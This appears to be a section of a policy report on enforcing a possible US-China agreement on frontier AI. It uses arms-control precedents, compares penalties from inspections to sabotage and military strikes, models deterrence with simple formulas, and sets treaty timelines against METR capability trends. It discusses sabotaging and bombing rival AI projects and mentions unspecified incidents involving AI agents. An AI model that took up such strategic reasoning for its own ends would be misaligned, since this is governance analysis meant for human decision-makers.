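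The review left out treaties between two countries, so it is less informative about a pact between the United States and China. One such treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 missiles under inspection. The review is good evidence that governments cannot assume a treaty will work just because states have signed it, but weaker evidence that adding penalties would fix a treaty that isn't working.

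Demanding inspections do not seem to stop states from ratifying arms-control agreements. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements to see why some signatories never ratify. Agreements with more verification mechanisms had slightly fewer such signatories, though the relationship was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that demanding agreements drive states away, but the comparison covers only agreements that survived negotiation. Negotiators sometimes remove inspections before anyone signs, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

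### The Soviet biological weapons programme

According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted that provision. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under civilian ministries or a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some of the plants could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

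In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Maintenance staff had not replaced a filter. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first public report to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt that October. American analysts then went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks.

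The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and kept investigators out. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, found this explanation plausible. Some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence for the accusation was thin, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The United States never filed the formal complaint that the convention allows, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

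Stronger evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the programme, without success. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme existed. By then the convention had been in force for 17 years. Meselson accepted that the anthrax had come from the compound only after he visited the city, saw autopsy slides and found that the victims had been downwind of it.

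Yeltsin promised to end the Soviet biological weapons programme but left the same officials in charge. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military sites, but the talks on access had failed by 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Financial help achieved more than diplomatic pressure. American and European funding to convert the civilian facilities gave foreigners access to them and assurance that the new work there was legitimate.

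This case is the closest precedent for a pact between the United States and China on AI research, because the violator was a superpower that could block any UN response. The accusation was correct, but it took more than a decade to persuade outsiders. A government that accused its rival of a secret training run might have even less evidence than the roadblocks and cluster of deaths in this case.

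### North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992. Within months, sample analysis by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more often than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

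North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after talks with the United States. Under a 1994 deal between the two countries, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month.

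The IAEA reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017, despite increasingly severe sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

The inspectors did their job, but their findings did not stop North Korea. The treaty also allows a member to leave with three months' notice. That is a short warning even for a nuclear programme, although North Korea did not test a weapon until 45 months after announcing its withdrawal. At the speeds assumed earlier, a state with 10,000 H100s could complete three AI training runs of 10^25 FLOP, one after another, before its notice expired.

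### Iran, from referral to war

An exiled opposition group exposed two secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002. Inspectors then found that Iran had hidden parts of its programme for about 18 years. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions that December. Iran kept building, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

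A deal in 2015 reversed some of this. In return for sanctions relief, Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. American officials estimated that, with these changes, Iran would need a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits.

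The United States was the first party to leave the Iran nuclear deal, in May 2018. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that American negotiators had designed the deal as a political agreement so that it would not need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Ratification might not have kept the United States in the deal, since in 2019 it also withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which it had ratified. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year after the American exit, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

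On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes badly damaged the sites, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes did not produce a lasting settlement, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran.

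The agreement with Iran was most effective while Iran was receiving something in return for accepting tight limits and inspections. Inspectors can show that one party is complying, but that may not keep the other party in the agreement.

### Syria under the chemical weapons ban

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its stockpile. By June 2014, ships had removed the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

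The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, found gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. Attacks with chlorine and sarin continued, and a joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for several of them, including a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Russia vetoed the team's renewal later that year. American missile strikes in 2017 did not end the attacks, and the United States, Britain and France struck again in 2018.

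The OPCW's members could act despite the veto because they decide by a two-thirds vote when they can't reach consensus. In June 2018 a majority gave the organisation its own power to identify who was responsible for an attack. In April 2021, four years after the sarin attack, they suspended Syria's voting rights. It was a mild penalty, though they had never imposed it on any member before. Inspectors gained wider access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, when the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might still need inspection.

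What Syria left out of its chemical weapons declaration is comparable to hidden chips in AI, and the chlorine used in attacks in Syria is comparable to an ordinary commercial model. Any country may own chlorine because it has many peaceful uses, so inspectors could not prevent the attacks by counting stocks.

### The Montreal Protocol and the missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in fridges, aerosols and insulating foam. Members have phased out about 98% of the chemicals it controls. They agreed not to trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost more trading partners as membership grew. With enough members, that loss could outweigh the gain from staying out. Wealthy members also created a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes.

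Atmospheric scientists found the best-known violation of the Montreal Protocol. All members had to stop making CFC-11 by 2010, but in May 2018 researchers led by the US government's atmospheric agency reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Campaigners and journalists soon found Chinese foam factories using it. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the increase to eastern China.

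China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back sharply. The violation had gone on for about six years before anyone reported it publicly, but governments ended much of it within about a year of the report. Members could check the Chinese government's figures against measurements of the atmosphere.

Ozone was also an easier problem than most. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* cites analysts who call it "benign" for the European Community, meaning that the member states' interests largely agreed. Environmental treaties in general have done worse. According to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater say many of them suffer from "institutional paralysis", with many meetings and decisions but little effect.

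### What the successes share

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success of the five. Iran's compliance between 2016 and 2018, the removal of Syria's declared chemicals, and North Korea's plutonium freeze were partial or temporary successes. In all four cases, outsiders could count or measure something physical. Iran also gained relief from sanctions by complying, North Korea received fuel, and Syria avoided an air strike. China could close illegal foam factories without giving up anything its government valued much.

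Enforcement also required the major powers to keep cooperating. Russia helped disarm Syria in 2013 but protected it from 2017 onward. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program when six powers negotiated together, and dropped them after one of the six left the agreement. This is the greatest difficulty for AI, because the United States and China are the parties most likely to commit a serious violation, and any response would need their cooperation. Both can veto Security Council resolutions.

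Penalties alone have a weak record in these cases. Sanctions pushed Iran towards a deal but did not stop North Korea, and air strikes did not produce lasting compliance in Syria or Iran. Hoffman's finding on enforcement concerns penalties that states accept in advance as part of a treaty, so these cases do not contradict it. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were penalties of this kind, and members did not have to renegotiate them for each country that stayed out.

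### How AI compares

| | Visible materials | Commercial value | Private actors | Speed of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Few, and easy to disguise as civilian work | Little | Almost none | Fast, since a laboratory can grow more from a small sample |
| North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes | Reactors, centrifuges and uranium | Little, apart from nuclear power | Mainly suppliers | Slow, since each bomb needs more material |
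| Syrian chemical weapons | Tonnes of chemicals, some with ordinary uses | Little for sarin, much for chlorine | Suppliers of ordinary chemicals | Slow, since a plant has to make each batch |
| CFCs | Factories, and a gas that scientists can measure in the air | Moderate, with substitutes available | A few large producers and many small users | Slow, since a factory has to make each tonne |
| Frontier AI | Large clusters of chips, but not small experiments or copied models | Very high | A few leading developers and many users of open-weight models | Hours |

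Before and during a large training run, AI looks most like the nuclear cases. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which would also fit enriched uranium. After training, a stolen or published model is more like a biological sample, because it is small and can be copied without the facility that produced it. Inspectors would have no equivalent of atmospheric CFC-11 to reveal that a copy was in use.

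No government in the five cases had to restrain an industry on which it was staking its economic future. CFC producers could sell substitutes to the same customers, but an AI developer that stops at a capability limit has no equivalent to sell. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of $110 billion for private AI investment in the United States alone. It also judges that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights. An agreement that dropped those checks to gain China's signature would repeat the bargain behind the Biological Weapons Convention.

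Private companies make the comparison with arms control less exact. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with weaker rules. They mention that Meta withheld a model from the EU and that dozens of firms asked the EU to delay the AI Act, though they consider it uncertain whether strict rules really drive companies abroad. Relying on voluntary promises is no safer, since an assessment they cite of companies' commitments to the White House found average compliance of only 53%.

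Private ownership also has an advantage, because a government can enforce the rules against private violators. In the CFC-11 case, China could act against factories that were breaking Chinese law, whereas the Soviet, North Korean, Iranian and Syrian governments were breaking the rules themselves. A government that wanted an AI agreement to last would have a similar reason to police its own developers. But it would have to act before a model spread. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

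## Responding to a violation

Once someone has copied a forbidden model, other governments can do little about it, so they may have only days or hours to act on a violation. Few governments could currently respond effectively in that time. Among the AI rules that several countries share, only the EU's provide for fines or for taking a model off the market. Otherwise, governments would have to rely on trade restrictions or go to the UN Security Council.

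### What governments could do today

Most international AI instruments provide no response to a violation. This is true of the summit declarations, the UN panel and dialogue, and, so far, China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-China incident channel. The Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe convention provide only weak responses.

The EU has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover (Bureau of AI, *EU AI Act Fines*). The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents and order a developer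 to correct a problem (Yicai 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose a systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission still depends on others to report problems. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

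The fines are large for an ordinary business but may be small compared with what a developer could gain by beating its rivals. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion would risk €1.2 billion, and could earn more than that by launching a few months early. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million would risk €15 million, a fraction of what a leading model costs to develop. A recall would hurt more, because it would cut the developer off from European customers. But the developer could still use the model inside its own offices in California, and nobody can recall open weights. The Commission also cannot fine a foreign government.

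The United States can put pressure on other countries through its control over advanced chips. On 19 November 2026 it began requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centre is in a third country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences, with an exception for American-owned users, because the US government fears the chips could end up in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies using remote computing to get round existing restrictions.

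The rule applies whether or not a Chinese developer keeps any safety commitment, so it gives Chinese developers no reason to keep one. Washington could use it for enforcement by offering to relax it in return for specific conduct, or by threatening to tighten it after a violation. The Treasury would be well placed to make such an offer, since it leads the AI talks with China and wrote the rule with the National Security Council. But American chip policy changes too often for such a threat to be dependable. In January 2026, ten months before this tightening, the government moved Nvidia's H200 chip from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported.

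The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. Either decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. If those five agreed, the council could act against a small state that sheltered a reckless developer. It could not act against the United States or China. Even against North Korea, it took more than three years to impose its first sanctions over nuclear weapons.

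### From a question to an air strike

Researchers have proposed responses that range from a written question to a military attack. The milder ones are easier to agree on and to reverse, but most of them punish the violator without stopping the work.

| Response | Who would decide | Likely speed | Would it stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification and inspection | The accuser, then the agreement's council | About a week | Only while inspectors are on site |
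| Suspension of benefits | The members or a certifying body | Weeks to years | No, unless the violator gives in |
| Denial of cloud access | The provider or its government | Minutes to days | Yes, if the violator rents its chips |
| Denial of new chips | Governments in the chip supply chain | Months to years | Not on chips the violator already owns |
| Economic sanctions | Each government, or the Security Council | Months to years | No, unless the violator gives in |
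| Sabotage | One government, in secret | Hours, after long preparation | For a time |
| Force | One government or a coalition | Days | At that site, if nobody has copied the model |

### Questions, inspections and orders to pause

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a government that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the draft treaty's Executive Council can order an inspection with 24 hours' notice.

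Even if the council agreed instantly, inspectors would arrive about six days after the complaint. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in half that time. During the final 24 hours of the six-day wait, officials from another member may watch the site and search vehicles as they leave. They might find chips in a lorry, but not a model that someone had already sent over a network. The accused government must also approve the inspectors, which gives it a way to delay them.

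This step is still worth having because many suspicions will be wrong. A company may have filed a form late, or a hospital may have bought an unusually large cooling plant. Finding that out before anyone imposes a penalty justifies a five-day delay.

If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, call for sanctions or require the violator to hand over its chips. The last measure would stop the activity if the violator complied.

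The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would allow earlier action. National AI safety institutes would examine large models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its developer paused. A host government with the right legal powers could order the pause within hours. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide, which shows how quickly a company can comply.

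The proposal works best when a company breaks the rules but its government follows them. The institutes have no power over a host government that refuses to act, because the treaty leaves enforcement to the states. The institutes would also have to judge compliance using tests that can't yet certify a model as safe, and a developer that stood to lose billions would contest any borderline result.

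### Taking away benefits

If an agreement gives its members something valuable, they can withdraw it from a violator. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed possible incentives for joining and consider trade and shared access to AI the most promising. One proposal they describe, by Robert Trager and others, would set up an international organisation to certify states that enforce safety standards. To stay certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

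Losing a certificate would be a penalty that members had accepted in advance, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. A certifying body could also withdraw the certificate as soon as it confirmed a failure, which could be faster than a vote among rival governments like the one that suspended Syria's voting rights.

This penalty would hurt a country that imports most of its AI. But it would do little to a country whose companies make the models everyone else wants to buy, since the other members would also lose access to those models.

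### Denying chips, cloud services and trade

Cloud companies can act faster than any government. Some proposals in the same review would require them to check who their customers are, report how much computing each one uses, and refuse service to unlicensed developers. A provider could stop a training run within minutes by closing the customer's account, though a run on the violator's own chips would continue.

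Withholding new chips works much more slowly. A government with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month without another delivery. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a longer contest in which the leading country pauses and a follower, six months behind, keeps going. In the model, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving the growth of its research capacity, which is roughly what chip restrictions aim to do, extends this to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader extends it to 14.9. The inputs are illustrative, but the results suggest that protecting research secrets could gain more time than withholding hardware.

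Chip controls also have gaps. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have bought advanced Nvidia chips without the necessary licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. But the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

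The target may also retaliate. In late 2025 the United States suspended an export rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals used in many high-technology products (Squire Patton Boggs). A country that enforces an AI agreement through its supply chain therefore has to consider which of its own supplies the violator controls.

Economic sanctions extend the pressure to the rest of the violator's economy. Each government decides whether to impose them unless the Security Council orders everyone to. Governments can announce sanctions in a day, but the target may not feel them for months, and the countries that impose them lose trade too. The draft treaty also lists restrictions on assets and visas. These could affect executives and engineers personally, and some engineers might leave the project if staying meant they could never work or travel abroad.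 Neither kind of sanction would interrupt a three-day training run.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang describe a harsher form of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would attack because both would be destroyed. A government that tried to build a dominant AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. They could tamper with it secretly, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every government expected this, none would gain by starting such a project.

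Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not calling for attacks. The approach they describe has an advantage over most treaty proposals because no Executive Council has to agree before a government acts. It also relies on sabotage, which states already use. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Stuxnet delayed the Iranian programme but did not end it.

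*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out the conditions under which the threat of sabotage could deter a rival. Governments must agree on, or at least announce, a clear line, and they must be able to see when a rival crosses it. The rival must also believe that they can and would carry out the threat. Each of these conditions is doubtful. No government has announced a level of AI capability at which it would attack. A huge training run might be easy to disrupt, but a collection of small research experiments would be much harder to target. Governments may also be too slow to prepare the necessary tools, and they might have to attack many times because a victim can restart its work.

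Sabotage also depends on a developer's security being strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough that rival governments can see the project's progress and break in. That balance seems hard to maintain, because a security flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence service may also let in a criminal group.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), calling it a promising alternative to a race, partly because it would slow both sides. Yet they warn that it could escalate into military conflict, and that AI may make projects much harder to sabotage. If cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they call "dangerously unstable". This is a serious weakness in a long-term plan, because every leading developer already has good reasons to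 strengthen its security.

### Force as a last resort

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose allows members to use force. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include seizing chips and bombing facilities. The member must first try other measures unless there is an emergency. It must also publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action or treat it as aggression. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

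They include these rules because they expect governments to consider force anyway, and think that a clear threat deters better than a vague one. The limits could prevent some abuses, but a single government decides whether to attack, and the review comes only afterwards. The target can also be a country that never joined and so never promised not to retaliate. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to states that have suffered an armed attack. Lawyers have long disputed whether that right covers a strike against a future danger.

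Military force could stop a project within days if the attacker knew where the chips were and struck before anyone copied the model. But an attack might also destroy the inspection system needed to find the next project. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors had left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years. Inspectors in Iran also lost much of their access as a result of the 2025 strikes.

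### When cheating pays

A response deters best if the violator expects it beforehand. Suppose that a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses S if others catch it in time to stop it. If the chance of this is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pS on average. It fails to pay only when

p > G / (G + S)

With S = 150, p has to exceed 40% for a gain of 100 and 87% for a gain of 1,000.

| Gain from cheating (G) | Chance of capture needed if the violator loses the gain | Chance needed if it keeps the gain |
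|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 67% |
| 150 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% | No chance is high enough |

The probability p depends on both detection and response. If inspectors discover 90% of violations but governments act in time on only half of those, p is 45%. That is just enough to deter a gain of 100 but far too little to deter a gain of 1,000.

The last column covers responses that come too late. The violator keeps the finished model and can only be punished afterwards, so p has to exceed G/S to deter the violation. This is the usual assumption in the standard game-theory model of inspections, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes. When the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is 150, a violator who is certain to be punished still ends up 850 better off.

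Later punishment deters even less if the violation gives a government a decisive advantage. A government whose new AI let it defeat its rivals' cyber defences or neutralise their nuclear forces could ignore sanctions or threaten anyone who imposed them. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of suffering the penalty of 150, it would expect to lose 15. Only the prospect that the violation would fail to bring the advantage could deter such a government, because no later penalty would be large enough.

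Faster checks could help governments respond to a violation in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that would report on compliance almost immediately. A government that broke the agreement would then have to gain a decisive advantage within hours, before its rivals also abandoned the limits. Few plans could succeed that quickly. However, chips secure enough for rival states to trust do not exist yet.

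In the standard inspection game, raising the penalty leads inspectors to check less, because fewer checks are enough to deter cheating, and the amount of cheating stays the same. This result assumes that both sides are perfectly rational, and the 2025 paper studies less idealised players. But finance ministries may well reason this way and use severe penalties as an excuse to cut the inspection budget.

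Gan applies similar arithmetic to a pause in AI development. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond, and 1 if its rival finds out and resumes the race. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is discovered, so a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. This is encouraging for negotiators who can't obtain perfect inspections.

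The monitoring that countries can afford can be enough to deter cheating without reliably preventing it. A government that cheated anyway, because it misjudged the odds or had a reckless leader, would succeed 68% of the time. Better monitoring would lower that figure, but each country will pay for monitoring only up to the value it gets from the pause. On Gan's numbers, the most that both countries would pay buys a 49% chance of discovering a secret project in time, and a 90% chance would cost about three and a half times as much.

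### Penalties that keep states away

Governments could try to deter violations that promise a large gain by setting an enormous penalty, but an honest state may suffer it by mistake. Monitoring equipment raises false alarms, and intelligence from human sources can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over its alleged weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles.

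The two problems pull the penalty in opposite directions. Suppose that membership is worth B to an honest state, and that it has a probability f of wrongly suffering the penalty S. It will join only if fS is less than B, which sets an upper limit on the penalty:

S < B / f

Once inside, it will obey only if honesty pays better than cheating. An honest member loses fS on average, so the penalty also has a lower limit:

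S > (1 − p)G / (p − f)

The table takes B as 12 and shows how much room is left between the limits.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time (p) | Chance of punishing an honest state (f) | Smallest penalty that deters a gain of 100 | Smallest penalty that deters a gain of 1,000 | Largest penalty that states will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 111 | 1,111 | 240 |
| 50% | 1% | 102 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
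| 90% | 5% | 12 | 118 | 240 |

In the first row, a penalty of 150 attracts members and deters cheating for a gain of 100. No penalty can do both when the gain is 1,000, because deterrence would require a penalty of 1,111, and states would refuse to join long before it reached that level. If the penalty were raised, states that would have cheated would stay out of the agreement instead.

Better evidence avoids this trade-off. Either cutting mistaken punishments to 1% or catching 90% of cheats allows a penalty large enough to deter cheating even for the bigger gain. Negotiators who can't agree on tougher sanctions may therefore make more progress by improving the evidence and the appeals process. States will also accept larger penalties as the agreement covers more of the world's AI capacity, because each member then gets more protection for the same obligations.

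Gan's model assumes that every finding is true, which rules out false accusations. Gan notes that if findings could be wrong, cooperation could be harder to achieve than the model suggests.

### If the United States or China breaks the rules

The states most likely to gain a decisive advantage by cheating are also the hardest to punish. The United States and China could each block an inspection under the draft treaty or veto a Security Council resolution. Most other countries depend on one or both of them for AI, so they would hesitate to cut themselves off.

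Third parties still have some influence. The EU could exclude an American or Chinese company from its market, and the Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making chips. Such pressure could influence a company that needed customers abroad, but it would have much less effect on a secret project that a government funded and considered vital to its security.

The two powers would therefore rely mainly on each threatening to resume development if the other cheats. This threat is easy to carry out and needs no council, but it works only if it is credible. A government that discovers a secret project can restart its own and compete for control, or wait and avoid the dangers of a race. In Gan's main example, restarting has a payoff of 1 and waiting has a payoff of 0.6, so the threat is credible.

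The answer changes when Gan sets the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 80%, as the scenario behind the model assumes. The leader would then rather wait than race, and the follower knows it. No amount of monitoring deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. So the more dangerous both governments believe a race would be, the less either can deter the other by threatening to resume one. In practice, that belief should also make governments less eager to cheat, but a leader who expected to win safely might still be tempted.

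The threat also gives less protection when the two countries are evenly matched. In Gan's main example, the follower has less computing power than the leader and depends heavily on the leader's ideas. With equal computing power and the same six-month lag, the follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China has far less computing power than the United States, so the main example may be the better guide for now, but less so if China closes that gap.

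The most promising case is a violation that the government did not want, like the Chinese factories' use of CFC-11. To stop such a violation before the rival responded, both governments would need domestic laws that let them enter a data centre and switch it off. Independent evaluators inside companies could help each government discover its own companies' violations before the rival does, although Wagman points out that they do not solve the problem between rival states.

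### How enforcement could start a war

A secret cyberattack on a training run may look the same as preparation for a wider attack, especially if the data centre also serves the armed forces. The victim then has to decide within hours whether to respond. A state that expects bombing to follow a cyberattack also has a reason to move its chips underground or scatter them before a crisis, which makes inspections harder and its rivals more suspicious.

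Suppose a government is 60% sure that a site is training a forbidden model. It believes a strike would have a 50% chance of stopping a real violation and a 10% chance of starting a major war. Overall, the strike would have a 30% chance of preventing a forbidden model and a 10% chance of causing a war. On average, it would do more good than harm only if the model would be more than a third as harmful as the war.

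A government that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction would conclude that it should attack, even if attacking made war much more likely, while one that regards AI as an ordinary industry would see the same strike as unprovoked aggression. The draft treaty's promise not to retaliate requires the accused country to accept the attacker's view of the danger, probably while denying that the project exists.

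Governments can reduce some of this danger by preparing beforehand. They can agree which evidence justifies which response, so that a late declaration does not lead to an attack, and they can agree to try reversible measures first. For example, the accused country could switch off the suspected chips while inspectors travelled to the site. If the accusation were false, the owner would have lost only a few days of computing.

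## Whether agreement can come in time and last

Governments would have to agree on such procedures before a crisis, and treaties usually take years.

### How long treaties take

In the table, the count starts when a government or group of governments formally proposed the idea.

| Treaty | First proposed | Signed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, by Ireland | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 11 years |
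| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972, by the Soviet Union and its allies | January 1993 | April 1997 | 25 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983, by Nordic countries | September 1987 | January 1989 | Nearly 6 years |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | May 1986, by the G7 | September 1986 | October 1986 | Under 6 months |

The starting dates are debatable. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years counting from 1980, when the Geneva disarmament body set up a working group, and the final talks on the Montreal Protocol lasted only nine months.

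The fastest and slowest treaties imposed very different obligations. The notification convention, which followed the Chernobyl disaster, obliges members to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets foreign inspectors into commercial plants, so negotiators had to settle how to protect trade secrets. An AI incident channel could plausibly come as quickly as the notification convention, but a limit on AI training checked by foreign inspectors looks much more like the Chemical Weapons Convention.

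Drafting rarely accounts for most of the time it takes to reach an agreement. India's prime minister called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954. Nine years later, after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text of a partial ban in less than two weeks, and it was in force by October 1963. They saved time by leaving out underground tests, because verifying a ban on those would have required inspectors.

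### What a year of diplomacy costs

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated on 20 November that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The best public models had reached 27 hours.

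That length would double 19 times in the time the Montreal Protocol took, which is too far ahead to extrapolate sensibly. The next year is a fairer comparison. The last column assumes progress slows to half the speed.

| Meeting | Months after the estimate | Task length at the current rate | At half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue, New York, May 2027 | About 6 | 86 hours | 48 hours |
| UN General Assembly debate, September 2027 | About 10 | 185 hours | 71 hours |
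| G20 summit in Britain, expected in late 2027 | About 12 | 272 hours | 86 hours |

At the current rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow from three or four working days to nearly seven working weeks before the G20 leaders met. Guterres's one-year deadline for a framework falls at about the same time. A binding text signed then would still need ratification, which took 15 months for the Montreal Protocol.

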